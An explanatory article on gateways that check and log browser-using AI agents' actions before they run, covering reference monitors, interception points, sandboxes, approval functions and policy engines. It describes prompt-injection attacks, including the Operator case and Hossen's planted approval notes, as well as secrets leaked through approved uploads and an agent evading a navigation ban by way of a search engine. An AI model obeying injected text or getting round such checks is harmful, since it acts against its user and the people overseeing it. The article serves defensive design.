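# Checking and logging the actions of browser-using AI agents before they run

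## Browser-using agents and the check placed in front of them

A browser-using agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and operates a browser to carry out a task a user gives it in ordinary language. Perplexity's Comet and Google's Chrome Auto Browse are commercial examples, and browser-use is an open-source framework for building others. The agent proposes actions, such as a click, a page load, a file write, or a call to a tool outside the browser. Many actions change nothing that matters, but others have a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as a placed order or a deleted file. A gateway sits between the agent and the browser, files and tools it uses. It checks each proposed action against a set of rules, called the policy, and records the result before the action can run.

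### The agent loop

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser-using agent as a language model and a runtime joined in a loop. The runtime captures the state of the current browser tab, for instance as a screenshot and the page's element tree, and sends it to the model. The model replies with the next action from a fixed list (click, scroll, navigate) and any details the action needs, such as a web address or the index of an element. The runtime executes the action and captures the new state, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. Some agents work from a text rendering of the page. In the format that *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses, a submit button appears as a line of text with a reference such as e12, and to click the button, the model gives that reference. Because the model only outputs text and the runtime carries out the action, a check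 can be placed between the two.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to buy a keyboard for under $50, save the invoice to a folder and file it in an expense tool. The agent searches a shop, picks a keyboard and reaches a checkout page with a total of $47.90. It may repeat its loop dozens of times, but only three actions have significant consequences: clicking to place the order (a browser action), saving the invoice to the folder (a file action) and calling the expense tool to submit the claim (a tool action).

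### The user's logins, and who gets to use them

The agent can place the order because the user has already signed in to the shop. The browser holds cookies that identify the user and attaches them to every request, so the shop receives a valid session and cannot tell whether the user or the agent placed the order. Meng and colleagues call this ambient authority. The agent has it for everything it does in that browser, whether or not the task needs it, so an agent sent to buy a keyboard can usually open the user's mail too.

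A browser's same-origin policy stops a script from one origin (the scheme, host and port of an address) from reading the pages of another. But an agent reads a page on one site and types into the next, as a person would, and so carries information between them. Darinor's blog post *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers and found four in which text on one page could be used to read data from another site through the agent.

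A prompt injection is text that someone writes into a page or file to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. It works because the model receives the page and the user's task together as text. Meng and colleagues analyse a real attack on OpenAI's Operator, in which the user asked the agent to investigate an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue, which anyone could have written, contained instructions to fetch the logged-in user's private email address from the forum Hacker News and send it to a domain that the attacker controlled. The attack did not require a flaw in the browser. Zverev and colleagues describe an advertisement on a shopping site that leads the agent to make a purchase with a saved payment method.

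Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, traces the problem to what the security literature calls a confused deputy. In the original case, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and let its callers name its output file. When a caller gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The authority came from one party and the choice of target from another, and nothing checked whether the authority was meant for that target. A browser-using agent gets its authority from the session and its target from the page.

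Hossen then measured how readily this happens, using agents built on browser-use and driven by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that the work could not proceed until someone cleared an access review, and recommended choosing the "default positive option" in that review. The agent followed the link and approved a third party's access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user delegated some setup work, and the agent registered a web address from the page as the destination for the account's billing events. The agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. In 92 runs with a harmless note instead, no agent attempted it. None of the planted notes told the model to disregard its task. When Hossen added a rule to the prompt that only the user's task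 could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded.

The 100 per cent success rate is partly due to the pages Hossen chose. Each scenario used a single direct note in plain view. On another version of the pages, a vaguer note in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 4 of 10 runs, though that is still too often for an agent that holds its user's logins.

### Why a log alone comes too late

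The easiest precaution is to record everything the agent does. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, show where it falls short. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and injected text leads the model to emit a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes a table called audit_log. A monitoring product can record the command, but only after the agent has attempted it, by which time the table may have gone. (Anyone who kept the monitoring data in that table would have lost the record too.)

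Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue for better records in *Auditable Agents*. They make the same distinction between blocking an action, which prevents harm while the system is running, and keeping a good record, which lets someone establish afterwards what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. In their hypothetical example, a company's agent reads customer records and emails information to someone who should never have had it. The next day, a thorough log would show exactly which records the agent read and on whose behalf it wrote, but the recipient would still have the email.

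Some side effects are reversible. A user can restore a file from a backup, for example, and for such actions a log and an attentive person may be enough. The keyboard order falls in between, because an honest shop will cancel it or accept a return, but a fraudulent one will keep the money. A check before execution is worth having for actions that nobody can reverse and for those whose reversal depends on someone else's goodwill.

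### The path of one action

Suppose now that a gateway stands in front of the keyboard-buying agent. The click that places the order passes through it in seven steps.

1. The model proposes an action, here a click on the element with reference e12.
2. The gateway intercepts the proposal before the browser receives it, and the agent waits. Designs differ in where they do this: in the agent's runtime, inside the browser or on the network.
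3. The gateway describes the action in terms that a rule can use: place an order, at this shop, for a total of $47.90.
4. The policy engine, the part of the gateway that applies the policy, judges the description and returns a verdict: allow, deny or hold for approval. The policy here allows one order under $50, so the verdict is allow. If no rule had matched, the engine would have returned its default verdict.
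5. The gateway writes a decision record, which states the proposed action and the verdict on it.
6. The browser executes the click.
7. The gateway writes an outcome record, which states what happened: an order number, perhaps, or an error page from the shop.

The third step, the click, is the hardest for the gateway to interpret. The gateway receives the invoice as a file path and some contents, and the expense claim as a tool name with its arguments. It receives the click as a bare reference or, worse, a pair of screen coordinates. Meng and colleagues point out that a rule about clicking at one coordinate is nonsensical, because the same spot can mean different things depending on the site, its state and the screen resolution. This difference between what the gateway receives and what the action means is the semantic gap. In *AgentWall*, a design for agents that run on a developer's own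 machine, Aravind (2026) calls for a common format in which different runtimes can describe their actions. Even with a common format, someone still has to work out that e12 spends money.

A held action follows the same path but waits for a reviewer's decision. In AEGIS, the code that intercepted the call checks for that decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. Meanwhile, the agent executes no tools and makes no further calls to its model. If the action is denied, the browser never receives it. The agent gets the refusal instead of a result, and can report it to the user or propose something else.

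The order of steps five and six is also a design choice. Aravind describes a similar path from the user's goal to the user's inspection of the record, in which logging comes after execution.

### Principles from the 1970s

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a similar problem for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson was concerned with malicious users who already had legitimate access and could run programs. A browser-using agent is in much the same position because it has a valid login and its next instruction may come from a stranger.

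Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that something should validate every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. One can picture the list as a table. Each row is a subject (a user or program), each column is an object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell holds the permitted operations, such as read or write. Anderson laid down three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

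- it must be tamper proof;
- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied these requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the mechanism either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

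Gateways can fail in the same ways. An agent that can write to the policy file can rewrite the policy. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS does not defend against tool calls that bypass the client software they instrumented. Unlike in Anderson's setting, the agent acts as the user, whose row in the table permits nearly everything, including the purchase of a $400 keyboard, so the agent needs its own row, written for the task.

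Anderson also thought there was little chance of making a system secure by retrofit, and a gateway placed in front of an existing browser is a retrofit. But Anderson made a partial exception for a system that answers database queries. Anderson thought such a system could be reasonably secure even on an ordinary machine, provided that it checked every reference to the data and its users had no other facilities, though a concealed flaw in the underlying software would remain a risk. A gateway can be about as secure at best, and only if the agent has no other way to reach the browser, the files or the tools.

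Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made that condition a general principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. If the gateway stores its approval of an order at this shop, and the agent then adds a second keyboard to the basket, the stored approval doesn't apply to the changed order.

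Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion. Access is absent until some rule grants it. The argument turns on how mistakes come to light. A faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse something legitimate, and someone soon complains. A faulty rule that excludes tends to let something through, and in normal use nobody notices. Suppose the gateway misreads the shop's price format and finds no total at all. Under "allow orders below $50" the purchase stops and the user wonders why. Under "deny orders of $50 or more" it proceeds at any price. (What to do when the policy engine itself gives no answer is a separate choice, between failing closed and failing open.)

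Meng and colleagues found the weakness of exclusion in preliminary experiments with browser-use. They forbade the agent to navigate directly to Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

### What the gateway leaves unchanged

A gateway limits what the agent can carry out, but does not change what the model proposes in response to its input. Hossen's experiment shows this, although its gate sits inside the service that receives the request rather than in front of the browser. Before each run, Hossen fixed the list of approvals and registrations that the user's task authorised, and the service rejected anything else. The agents were still misled into sending the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, but the service rejected all 103 requests. In all 73 runs where the task did name the action, it went through.

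In 49 of the 53 gated runs that involved an access approval, the agent also passed the injected instruction on to the user by listing approval of the request as a next step in its final answer. If users had followed this advice and approved the request themselves, a gateway that checks only the agent's actions would have had nothing to intercept.

The check does not consider what happens inside the model, so its protection need not depend on the model behaving well. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted component. Zverev and colleagues go further and assume in their analysis that the attacker chooses the model's output whenever untrusted content has entered its input. The software around the model still checks every action.

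A misled agent may still do harm without breaking a rule. CELLMATE blocks requests that the policy does not permit but, by design, does not track whether untrusted text influenced a request. For example, a planted review could lead the agent to buy a worthless keyboard for $49, and a policy that permits one order under $50 would allow the purchase.

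## Where actions are intercepted

The three actions in the keyboard task leave the agent by different routes. To place the order, the model emits a tool call to click element e12, and the agent's runtime turns this into a command for the browser driver, the software that operates the browser. The browser clicks the button, the page's script runs, and an HTTP request goes over the network to the shop. A second tool call saves the invoice to the file system. A third sends the expense claim to a tool server, often one that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A gateway can intercept actions at any of these points, but it receives different data at each.

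| Interception point | Keyboard order | Invoice file | Expense claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tool call | A click on e12 | The path and contents | The tool's name, the amount and other arguments |
| Driver command | A command of the type "click" | A download, if the browser fetches the file | Nothing, unless the agent files the claim on a web page |
| HTTP request | A request to the shop's order address | The request that fetches the invoice, but not the write to the folder | The request, if it comes from the browser |
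| Tool gateway | Nothing, or a click on e12 if the browser is itself behind a tool server | The path and contents, if a tool server writes the file | The tool's name and arguments, and the server's reply |
| Operating system or network | A connection to the shop | The actual location of the write | A connection to the expense service |

### Tool calls and driver commands

A check in the agent's runtime works for the expense claim, because the call includes the amount, but not for the order. Zverev and colleagues point out that a tool for sending email has one well-defined effect, while a click may follow a link, trigger a request to another site or delete an account. The effect of a click depends on the page's scripts and the site's server, so a runtime check cannot determine it in advance.

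In the SPIDES system, the user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the elements of their pages to state whether they vouch for the content and who may read it. SPIDES treats every click, navigation and form submission aimed at a trusted site as consequential. It does not try to work out what a button does, so it treats a click on "next page" the same as a click on "place order". If untrusted content has influenced the agent, SPIDES asks the user before letting any of these actions through. To avoid constant questions, it replaces untrusted text, such as a customer review, with a placeholder, so that the agent can go on shopping without having read it.

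A single tool call can also contain several actions. The test harness in *Anchor* (2026), a paper on verifying the work of agents, gives the model one browser tool that accepts a list of up to seven actions. A check on that call has to judge each action separately, or one verdict might cover both changing an item's quantity and placing the order.

The next place to check actions is the driver. The *Security* page of agent-browser, a command-line program that agents use to operate a browser, describes one such check. It sorts commands into categories such as navigate, click, fill, download and upload, and a policy allows or denies whole categories. A compound command counts under each of its parts. For example, a rule against clicking also applies to a command that finds a button by its label and then clicks it, and a command that opens an address before reading the page also counts as navigation.

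This stops a forbidden operation from getting through under another command's name, but the check still doesn't account for what a click does. One of the page's example policies allows only navigating, reading pages, clicking, scrolling and waiting. An agent under that policy could still place the order by clicking, even though it could not download the invoice.

### The semantic gap and the HTTP request

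Meng and colleagues conclude that clicks are the wrong thing to judge, because a click at a given coordinate has no fixed meaning. This is less of a problem for other software. A program requests a named file from its operating system, and an Android app requests access to a service from the Android framework, so a policy author can write rules about those requests. With a browser-using agent, the policy author thinks in terms of orders and payments, but the agent acts through clicks and keystrokes.

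One approach is to intercept the request that a click sends to the website's server, rather than the click itself. Any action that changes something on a website has to send such a request, and the request identifies the change in a way that the click does not. On GitLab, a code-hosting platform, a POST request (the type that submits data) to a particular address under the user's settings adds a login key to the account. The agent may have reached that settings page through a menu, a search engine or a typed address, but the request is the same, so one rule covers all three.

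A gateway still needs a way to identify the requests that matter. CELLMATE uses an agent sitemap, a file in which a website's developers match HTTP requests to named actions. In the sample that Meng and colleagues wrote for Amazon, a request to view the basket page is called ViewCart, a request that changes the basket is UpdateCart, and a request to the checkout's order URL is PlaceOrder. Policies refer to these names. For example, a policy can allow ViewCart, and allow PlaceOrder if the total is at most $50. For GitLab, they built a sitemap of 51 project functions by hand from the application's routing table, which already connects each type of request to the code that handles it.

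The $50 limit is harder to enforce because Amazon's basket total appears on the checkout page but not in the request. The sitemap entry for PlaceOrder must therefore also state where on the page to find the total. CELLMATE adds a script to the page that watches that element and stores its latest value, because the checkout page is gone by the time the browser sends the order. (Pages that change after the check are a separate problem, part of keeping the approved and executed actions the same.) Checking the HTTP request means the check no longer depends on how the agent clicked, but it can still depend on the page. A redesign of the checkout could break the lookup unless the shop gives the total a stable label.

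CELLMATE intercepts requests with a Chrome extension, which looks each one up in a table compiled from the policies. An extension is easy to install and has a good view of the browser's activity, but this approach requires trusting every other extension that can alter requests. Meng and colleagues considered two other positions. A firewall or proxy outside the browser can block traffic authoritatively, but its control is coarse and it may disturb unrelated connections. A check in the browser's own code gives the strongest guarantee, but someone has to maintain a modified browser or persuade the vendor to include the check. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) uses this second approach in SOPGuard, which builds the separation between sites into BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent inside.

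The design rests on several assumptions:

- the browser is trustworthy and contains no malicious extension that interferes with requests;
- the agent acts only within web pages, and cannot change browser settings, read local files or open the developer tools;
- websites supply sitemaps that include all of their security-relevant actions.

A company can enforce the restrictions on the browser through Chrome's administrative settings. These restrictions also put two of the three actions in the keyboard task outside CELLMATE's scope, because it covers neither a write to a local folder nor a call to a separate expense tool. The extension would work for the third action, the order itself, if the shop had a good sitemap. In a GitLab case study, it blocked all twelve scripted attacks. CELLMATE does not cover WebSockets, which Meng and colleagues leave to future work. Many sites use these long-lived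 connections for live updates, and the messages are often in a private binary format that a general-purpose check cannot interpret.

The assumption about sitemaps is the most likely to fail. Meng and colleagues expect developers to write them for the same reasons they already write security headers and documentation. Where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, CELLMATE falls back to the protection that existed without it. They doubt that websites will soon offer MCP tools for their important functions, noting that most sites took about two decades to adopt encryption. Sitemaps could be adopted just as slowly, although a trusted third party can write one for a shop that has none, which makes adoption somewhat easier.

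### What a domain allowlist leaves out

A cruder check on HTTP requests uses only their destination. In agent-browser, the user can set a domain allowlist, and the program then blocks page loads and requests for scripts, images and data from any domain not on it. This needs no cooperation from websites. The allowlist cannot distinguish looking at the keyboard from ordering it, since both requests go to the shop. Most sites also load parts of their pages from other domains. The user has to add those domains for the pages to work, and each one is another place the agent can send data.

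The documentation describes other limits. An allowlist protects the user only if it is in force before any page runs, so agent-browser does not allow it with a browser that is already running, a saved browser profile or a restored session. This is inconvenient because agents' usefulness depends so much on the user's existing logins. A cloud browser, which runs on a provider's machines, may load resources before agent-browser connects to it, and agent-browser cannot block those retroactively. It also rejects the allowlist option for Safari and iOS, where it cannot install the necessary controls.

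Traffic other than ordinary HTTP requests needs separate treatment. Inside the page, agent-browser blocks WebSockets on what its documentation calls a best-effort basis. WebRTC, which browsers use for calls and other direct connections, does not pass through the HTTP check, so the program switches it off in supported browsers while an allowlist is active. The documentation says the allowlist is not an operating-system firewall and recommends a separate network control for anyone who needs a boundary below the browser.

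### Gateways in front of tools

For the expense claim, a check can sit between the agent and its tool servers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a central gateway that carries all MCP traffic, so an organisation can observe and control every agent's calls and the replies to them. The extra hop adds delay unless the gateway runs close to the agents.

The claim reaches such a gateway as a named call with an amount, a date and a description. Somebody still has to relate those arguments to the policy. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a component called a connector, which translates each exchange into who is acting, what the action is, and which resource, records and fields it touches. A rule can then apply to the amount, not just the tool's name. The gateway picks the policy using an identity that the platform supplies, not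 anything in the call, so a misled agent cannot get a more lenient policy by claiming to be another agent. The gateway also checks the reply, which helps when a harmless-looking query returns records that the agent should not read. The published prototype works only with mock services.

A gateway can also leave some checks to the service behind it. In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the gateway checks whether an identity may reach a tool, and the service checks which data that identity may access. The gateway needs no rules about individual mailboxes or records, but it must forward a credential with suitably limited scope. If it forwarded the user's full authority, the expense system would accept any claim the user could have filed, including one prompted by a stranger's web page.

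An MCP gateway can't intercept the keyboard order if the agent controls its browser directly. Some agents reach the browser through MCP, for instance with the server for Playwright, the browser automation tool that Zverev and colleagues modified for SPIDES. Every click then passes through the gateway, but the gateway still receives it as a click on element e12.

### Guards before dispatch and sandboxes during execution

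The operating system can restrict which files a process writes and which addresses it contacts, whichever tool or command it uses. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares this kind of sandbox with a guard that inspects tool calls before the agent dispatches them. The agent in the study worked on small coding tasks rather than in a browser, but the same questions apply to its files and uploads as to the invoice and the expense claim.

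The guard and the sandbox each have information that the other lacks. For a file write, the guard receives the path that the model wrote, while the sandbox acts on the location it leads to. For an upload, the guard receives the service name and the full request body, but the sandbox has only the network destination. For a shell command, the guard receives a line of text whose effects may be hard to predict, while the sandbox controls the file and network accesses that the command attempts. In one experiment, an attack tried to write to a protected file through an alias. The guard let the write through and the file changed, but the sandbox blocked the same attack.

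In a pilot of 110 runs, Singh and Srinivasa tested the controls separately and together. They ran each configuration twice on each of seven attack scenarios and four harmless tasks.

| Configuration | Attack runs with harm | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 |
| Both, with delivery of approved uploads | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
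| Both, with delivery and a check for secret lines | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 |

The sandbox cut off the network and made the protected files read-only. No attack run caused harm, but the two legitimate uploads failed because they needed the network. To restore them, Singh and Srinivasa let a component outside the sandbox deliver any request that the guard had approved. The uploads worked again, but so did the two attacks in which injected text made the agent send a secret to the approved service. The guard had received the secret in the body of the request, but it checked only the address.

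The last configuration also refused any upload that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. This was enough in the pilot, but in a larger set of 300 runs, two attacks on the same task got past it because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line.

A sandbox can block harmful actions that a guard wrongly approves, and a guard can let useful requests through a boundary that would otherwise have to stay closed. How well the combination protects depends on the rule for what may pass through that boundary. In a follow-up with two existing products, adding the guard SafeAgents to the sandbox OpenShell brought no visible benefit while the network stayed closed, because the sandbox alone had already prevented all the observed harm. These experiments were small and used one locally run model and attacks that did not adapt to the defences, so the counts don't show how often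 such failures happen elsewhere. But the two successful disclosures show that approving an address does not determine what may be sent there.

### No second route to the resource

A check has no effect on an action that bypasses it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access. For a gateway, this means that the agent must have no other route to the resource, and that the gateway, not the agent, must hold the credentials.

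If the agent in the keyboard task also has a shell and a copy of the key to the expense service, it can file a claim from the shell and bypass the gateway in front of the expense tool. Removing tools from the list the model reads is not enough, because, as *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* points out, a tool that remains callable still needs a check where it executes. When the agent is supposed to use only the browser, the harness in *Anchor* hides the file, shell and editing tools and also rejects any call to them.

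Giving credentials only to the proxy that checks actions protects against bypass routes that nobody anticipated. *Mandato* (2026) describes a proxy between agents and MCP servers. The servers accept connections only from the proxy's cryptographic identity, so an agent that discovered a server's address still could not open a session there.

This is harder to do with a browser. A password vault in agent-browser stores the user's passwords on the local machine and fills in the login form when the agent names a saved account. The password never enters the model's context, so the agent cannot be tricked into revealing it. But the login leaves a session cookie in the browser, so the agent can still spend the money without knowing the password. For websites, the gateway therefore has to control access to the logged-in browser.

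The mechanism that intercepts actions cannot include the model. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, counts the gateway, the policy engine, the approval service and the log among the trusted components, and treats the model's output, retrieved pages, tool results and all natural-language instructions as untrusted. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" may make a model more careful, but the model can ignore it. Muruaga also notes that checking each action separately can miss a harmful combination. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email can leak a document without exceeding either permission, so a gateway that intercepts every action may still need a record of earlier actions.

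### Approval functions in agent frameworks

Agent frameworks already include functions that look like gates. A developer can pause a run for a person's approval, cancel it or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether an action can still take effect after such a function has supposedly stopped the run. The six frameworks tested were LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

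The tests used no language model. Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show each failure and recorded when its side effects happened. The main finding was that when a framework ran several branches of a task at once and one branch paused for approval, an action on a neighbouring branch still executed, and a later rejection could not undo it. This happened in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so this test did not apply to it.

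In Khan's test of 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, the fault affected only actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request. All 577 of these ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions placed after the request on its own branch. If a developer puts the approval directly before the keyboard order, the order will therefore wait as expected. But pausing the run may not stop everything else, so the expense claim could go in while the user is still considering the order.

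Failures in other functions varied more between frameworks. In both versions of LangGraph, an action that had run just before the pause ran again when the workflow resumed. In all five Python frameworks, cancelling a run could leave a tool working in the background, and its side effect occurred after the caller had received confirmation that the run was cancelled. Some frameworks also reported a timeout even though the action later completed.

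Khan then connected real models to LangGraph, using three tasks chosen because they tend to produce parallel actions. Without an external gate, an action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Out of 300 runs per model, this happened in 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. LangGraph executed the risky combination every time a model proposed it.

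These figures do not measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. On τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks, the models mostly read information in parallel and made changes one at a time, and Khan never observed a sensitive action combined with a harmless lookup. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying people, it proposed both at once in all 500 runs. A model's tendency to make changes one at a time varies with the task, so it is a poor substitute for a gate.

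Khan argues that there are only three possibilities when branches run in parallel and a pause holds only its own branch. The framework can make all consequential branches wait, which gives up the parallelism; it can let some actions escape; or a component independent of the step's schedule can admit each action individually. A framework could include that component, but Khan built it as a separate program, SoundGate, so that it would work with different frameworks and keep working when they are updated. A small wrapper around each tool submits the action to SoundGate and performs it only after receiving a release. SoundGate holds actions that await approval and refuses those that a person has rejected, that have already run, or that belong to a cancelled run. With SoundGate, no action escaped in the same 1,200 runs.

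That result holds only if every tool has its wrapper. If a developer forgets one, the tool still works, and nobody notices that its calls bypass the gate. Khan's static checker finds direct calls that lack a wrapper, but it can miss calls that the program builds at runtime and calls inside third-party code.

Khan made mediation structural by having the operating system enforce it, so that it no longer depends on the developer's memory. One arrangement places the tool's process in a private network from which it can reach only the gate. Another uses the Linux kernel to block the process's connections to any other address. Under either arrangement, a tool without a wrapper fails the first time it tries to contact an outside service, and the error alerts the developer. Khan ran the integrations for all five Python frameworks inside the private network, and the gate worked as before while the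 kernel blocked the direct connections.

Network rules do not cover local files, shared memory or messages between processes on the same machine. Khan added kernel restrictions that block these by default but can allow writes to one chosen folder. The tool could then save the invoice in the user's invoice folder and nowhere else, although the gate itself would still have to be trustworthy.

This arrangement suits a browser less well, because a browser has to reach the open web. An operator can confine the agent's process and let it reach the browser only through the gateway, but the gateway then receives clicks again. To judge the keyboard order by its effect, a check has to read the request as it leaves the browser.

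## How the verdict on an action is reached

A policy engine judges a description of an action, so its verdict can be no better than that description. "Click e12" gives it almost nothing to work with. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, define a fuller one. Their system governs agents that act through phone screens, APIs and tools, and it converts every pending action into a record with the same nine fields. For the keyboard order, the record might look like this:

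| Field | Keyboard order |
|---|---|
| Session | The keyboard task, including the agent's earlier actions |
| Agent | The shopping agent, acting for this user |
| Channel | The browser |
| Action type | Place an order |
| Target | The checkout at the shop's origin |
| Payload (the arguments) | One keyboard, $47.90 |
| Provenance (where the data came from) | The shop's product and checkout pages |
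| Other context | The user's request: one keyboard under $50 |
| Time | When the agent proposed the action |

The agent is a poor choice to fill in these fields, because a misled agent could report that a stranger's text came from the user. OpenAgentFlow therefore takes provenance from the components that carry out the actions. For example, when a contacts lookup returns a phone number, the system stores the number with its source and can recognise it later in the body of an email, even if a different agent writes the email. Its fixed rules ignore any provenance that only an agent claims. However, the system can track only values that passed through a component it watches.

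The user's identity needs to be established with the same care. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a policy system that identifies the user and their role from credentials it validates itself.

### Matching an action against lists of rules

The simplest policies are lists. In agent-browser, a policy file sets a default verdict and lists the allowed and denied action categories. A separate setting lists the categories that need confirmation. The documentation does not state which list takes precedence when a category appears in more than one. The steps below take the cautious approach of checking the denied categories first, then those that need confirmation, then the allowed ones.

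1. Split the command into the actions it contains, for example a lookup and a click.
2. Find the category of each action. The lookup belongs to "get" and the click to "click".
3. If the deny list contains the category, deny the action.
4. Otherwise, if the confirmation setting contains it, hold the action for approval.
5. Otherwise, if the allow list contains it, allow the action.
6. If no list contains it, return the default verdict. An empty allow list matches nothing, so it also leads here.
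7. Give the whole command the strictest verdict that any of its parts received.

A policy for the keyboard task could be:

```json
{
  "default": "deny",
  "allow": ["navigate", "snapshot", "get", "click",
            "fill", "scroll", "wait", "download"],
  "deny": ["eval"]
}
```

The "eval" category covers running scripts in the page. Suppose the user also asks to confirm downloads, and that the agent files the claim and attaches the invoice on the expense service's website, since agent-browser only operates a browser.

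| Proposed action | Categories | Matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the "Place order" button and click it | get, click | Both are on the allow list | Allow |
| Download the invoice | download | The confirmation setting | Hold for approval |
| Attach the invoice to the claim | upload | None | Deny, by default |

The engine has followed the policy correctly, but the results are almost the opposite of what the user wants. The $47.90 order goes through without approval, saving a document needs approval, and the claim fails. Allowing uploads would fix the claim, but preventing unapproved orders is harder. Requiring confirmation for clicks would stop the agent at every search result. Even if the policy denied clicks, an agent with permission to "interact", the separate category where agent-browser puts key presses, could move the focus to the order button and press Enter.

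A gateway that receives the fuller description can apply rules with conditions:

- allow an order at this shop if the total is at most $50 and the agent has not already placed one;
- allow a file write inside the invoice folder;
- allow an expense claim if its amount equals the total on the invoice;
- deny everything else.

The first rule depends on the session's history. Without the rule's second condition, the agent could order the same keyboard ten times, because each order would be under $50.

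Rules like these can also conflict. If a company adds a rule that denies purchases from unapproved shops, one rule could allow the keyboard order while another denies it. In FORGE, a denial always overrides a permission, and the default verdict applies only when neither kind of rule matches. The same engine can therefore run a policy that lists forbidden actions, with "allow" as its default, or one that lists permitted actions, with "deny" as its default.

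### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Suppose the user now asks the agent to look up the keyboard's delivery date in their email and then post a question about the keyboard on a public forum. A policy for this task has to let the agent read the mailbox and post on the forum. If the agent follows instructions in a planted forum comment and includes the user's home address in its post, this is the kind of harmful combination Muruaga describes, in which the policy allows each individual action.

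An agent can leak data from one site to another without an attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* describes a test in which one site's page contained a frame showing a page from another site. The user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. With all three models tested in BrowserOS, the agent copied data from the framed site into the outer one in every run. The test found no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no planted text.

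Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a policy should judge the path of actions, since that is where the violation lies. They define each policy as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the sequence of steps it has completed, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is information shared across all of the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. An ordinary permission list is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1.

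The other inputs allow rules that a permission list cannot express. One example rule denies external actions by a high-risk agent unless the path contains a human approval. Another concerns data leaks. Each source of data has a sensitivity level, and when the agent proposes to send something outside the organisation, the policy returns the highest level the agent has accessed so far, divided by the maximum possible level. If the mailbox, at level 3 out of 5, is the most sensitive source accessed, the forum post scores 0.6. The engine can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether anyone has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

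When agents work together, the verdict on an action may depend on the information they share. In a bank, one agent might read about a pending deal and then delegate work to an agent on the trading side. Each stays within its permissions, but together they carry information across a barrier that the bank has to maintain. Only an engine that monitors both agents can stop this.

If several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score:

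v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The paper interprets the combined score v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which is correct only if the violations are independent. The engine then allows, pauses or blocks the action, depending on thresholds that the organisation sets. The paper acknowledges that an action can be paused or blocked even when no single policy gives it a high score. For example, five policies that each return 0.2 give a combined score of about 0.67.

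The framework is conceptual, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. In the reference implementation they describe, the scores indicate how serious a concern is, because nobody has yet collected enough labelled runs to turn them into probabilities. The leak policy also doesn't distinguish harmless posts from harmful ones. Once the agent has read the mailbox, the policy gives the same 0.6 to a post asking whether the keyboard has a backlight and a post containing the user's address.

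### Rules about where data came from

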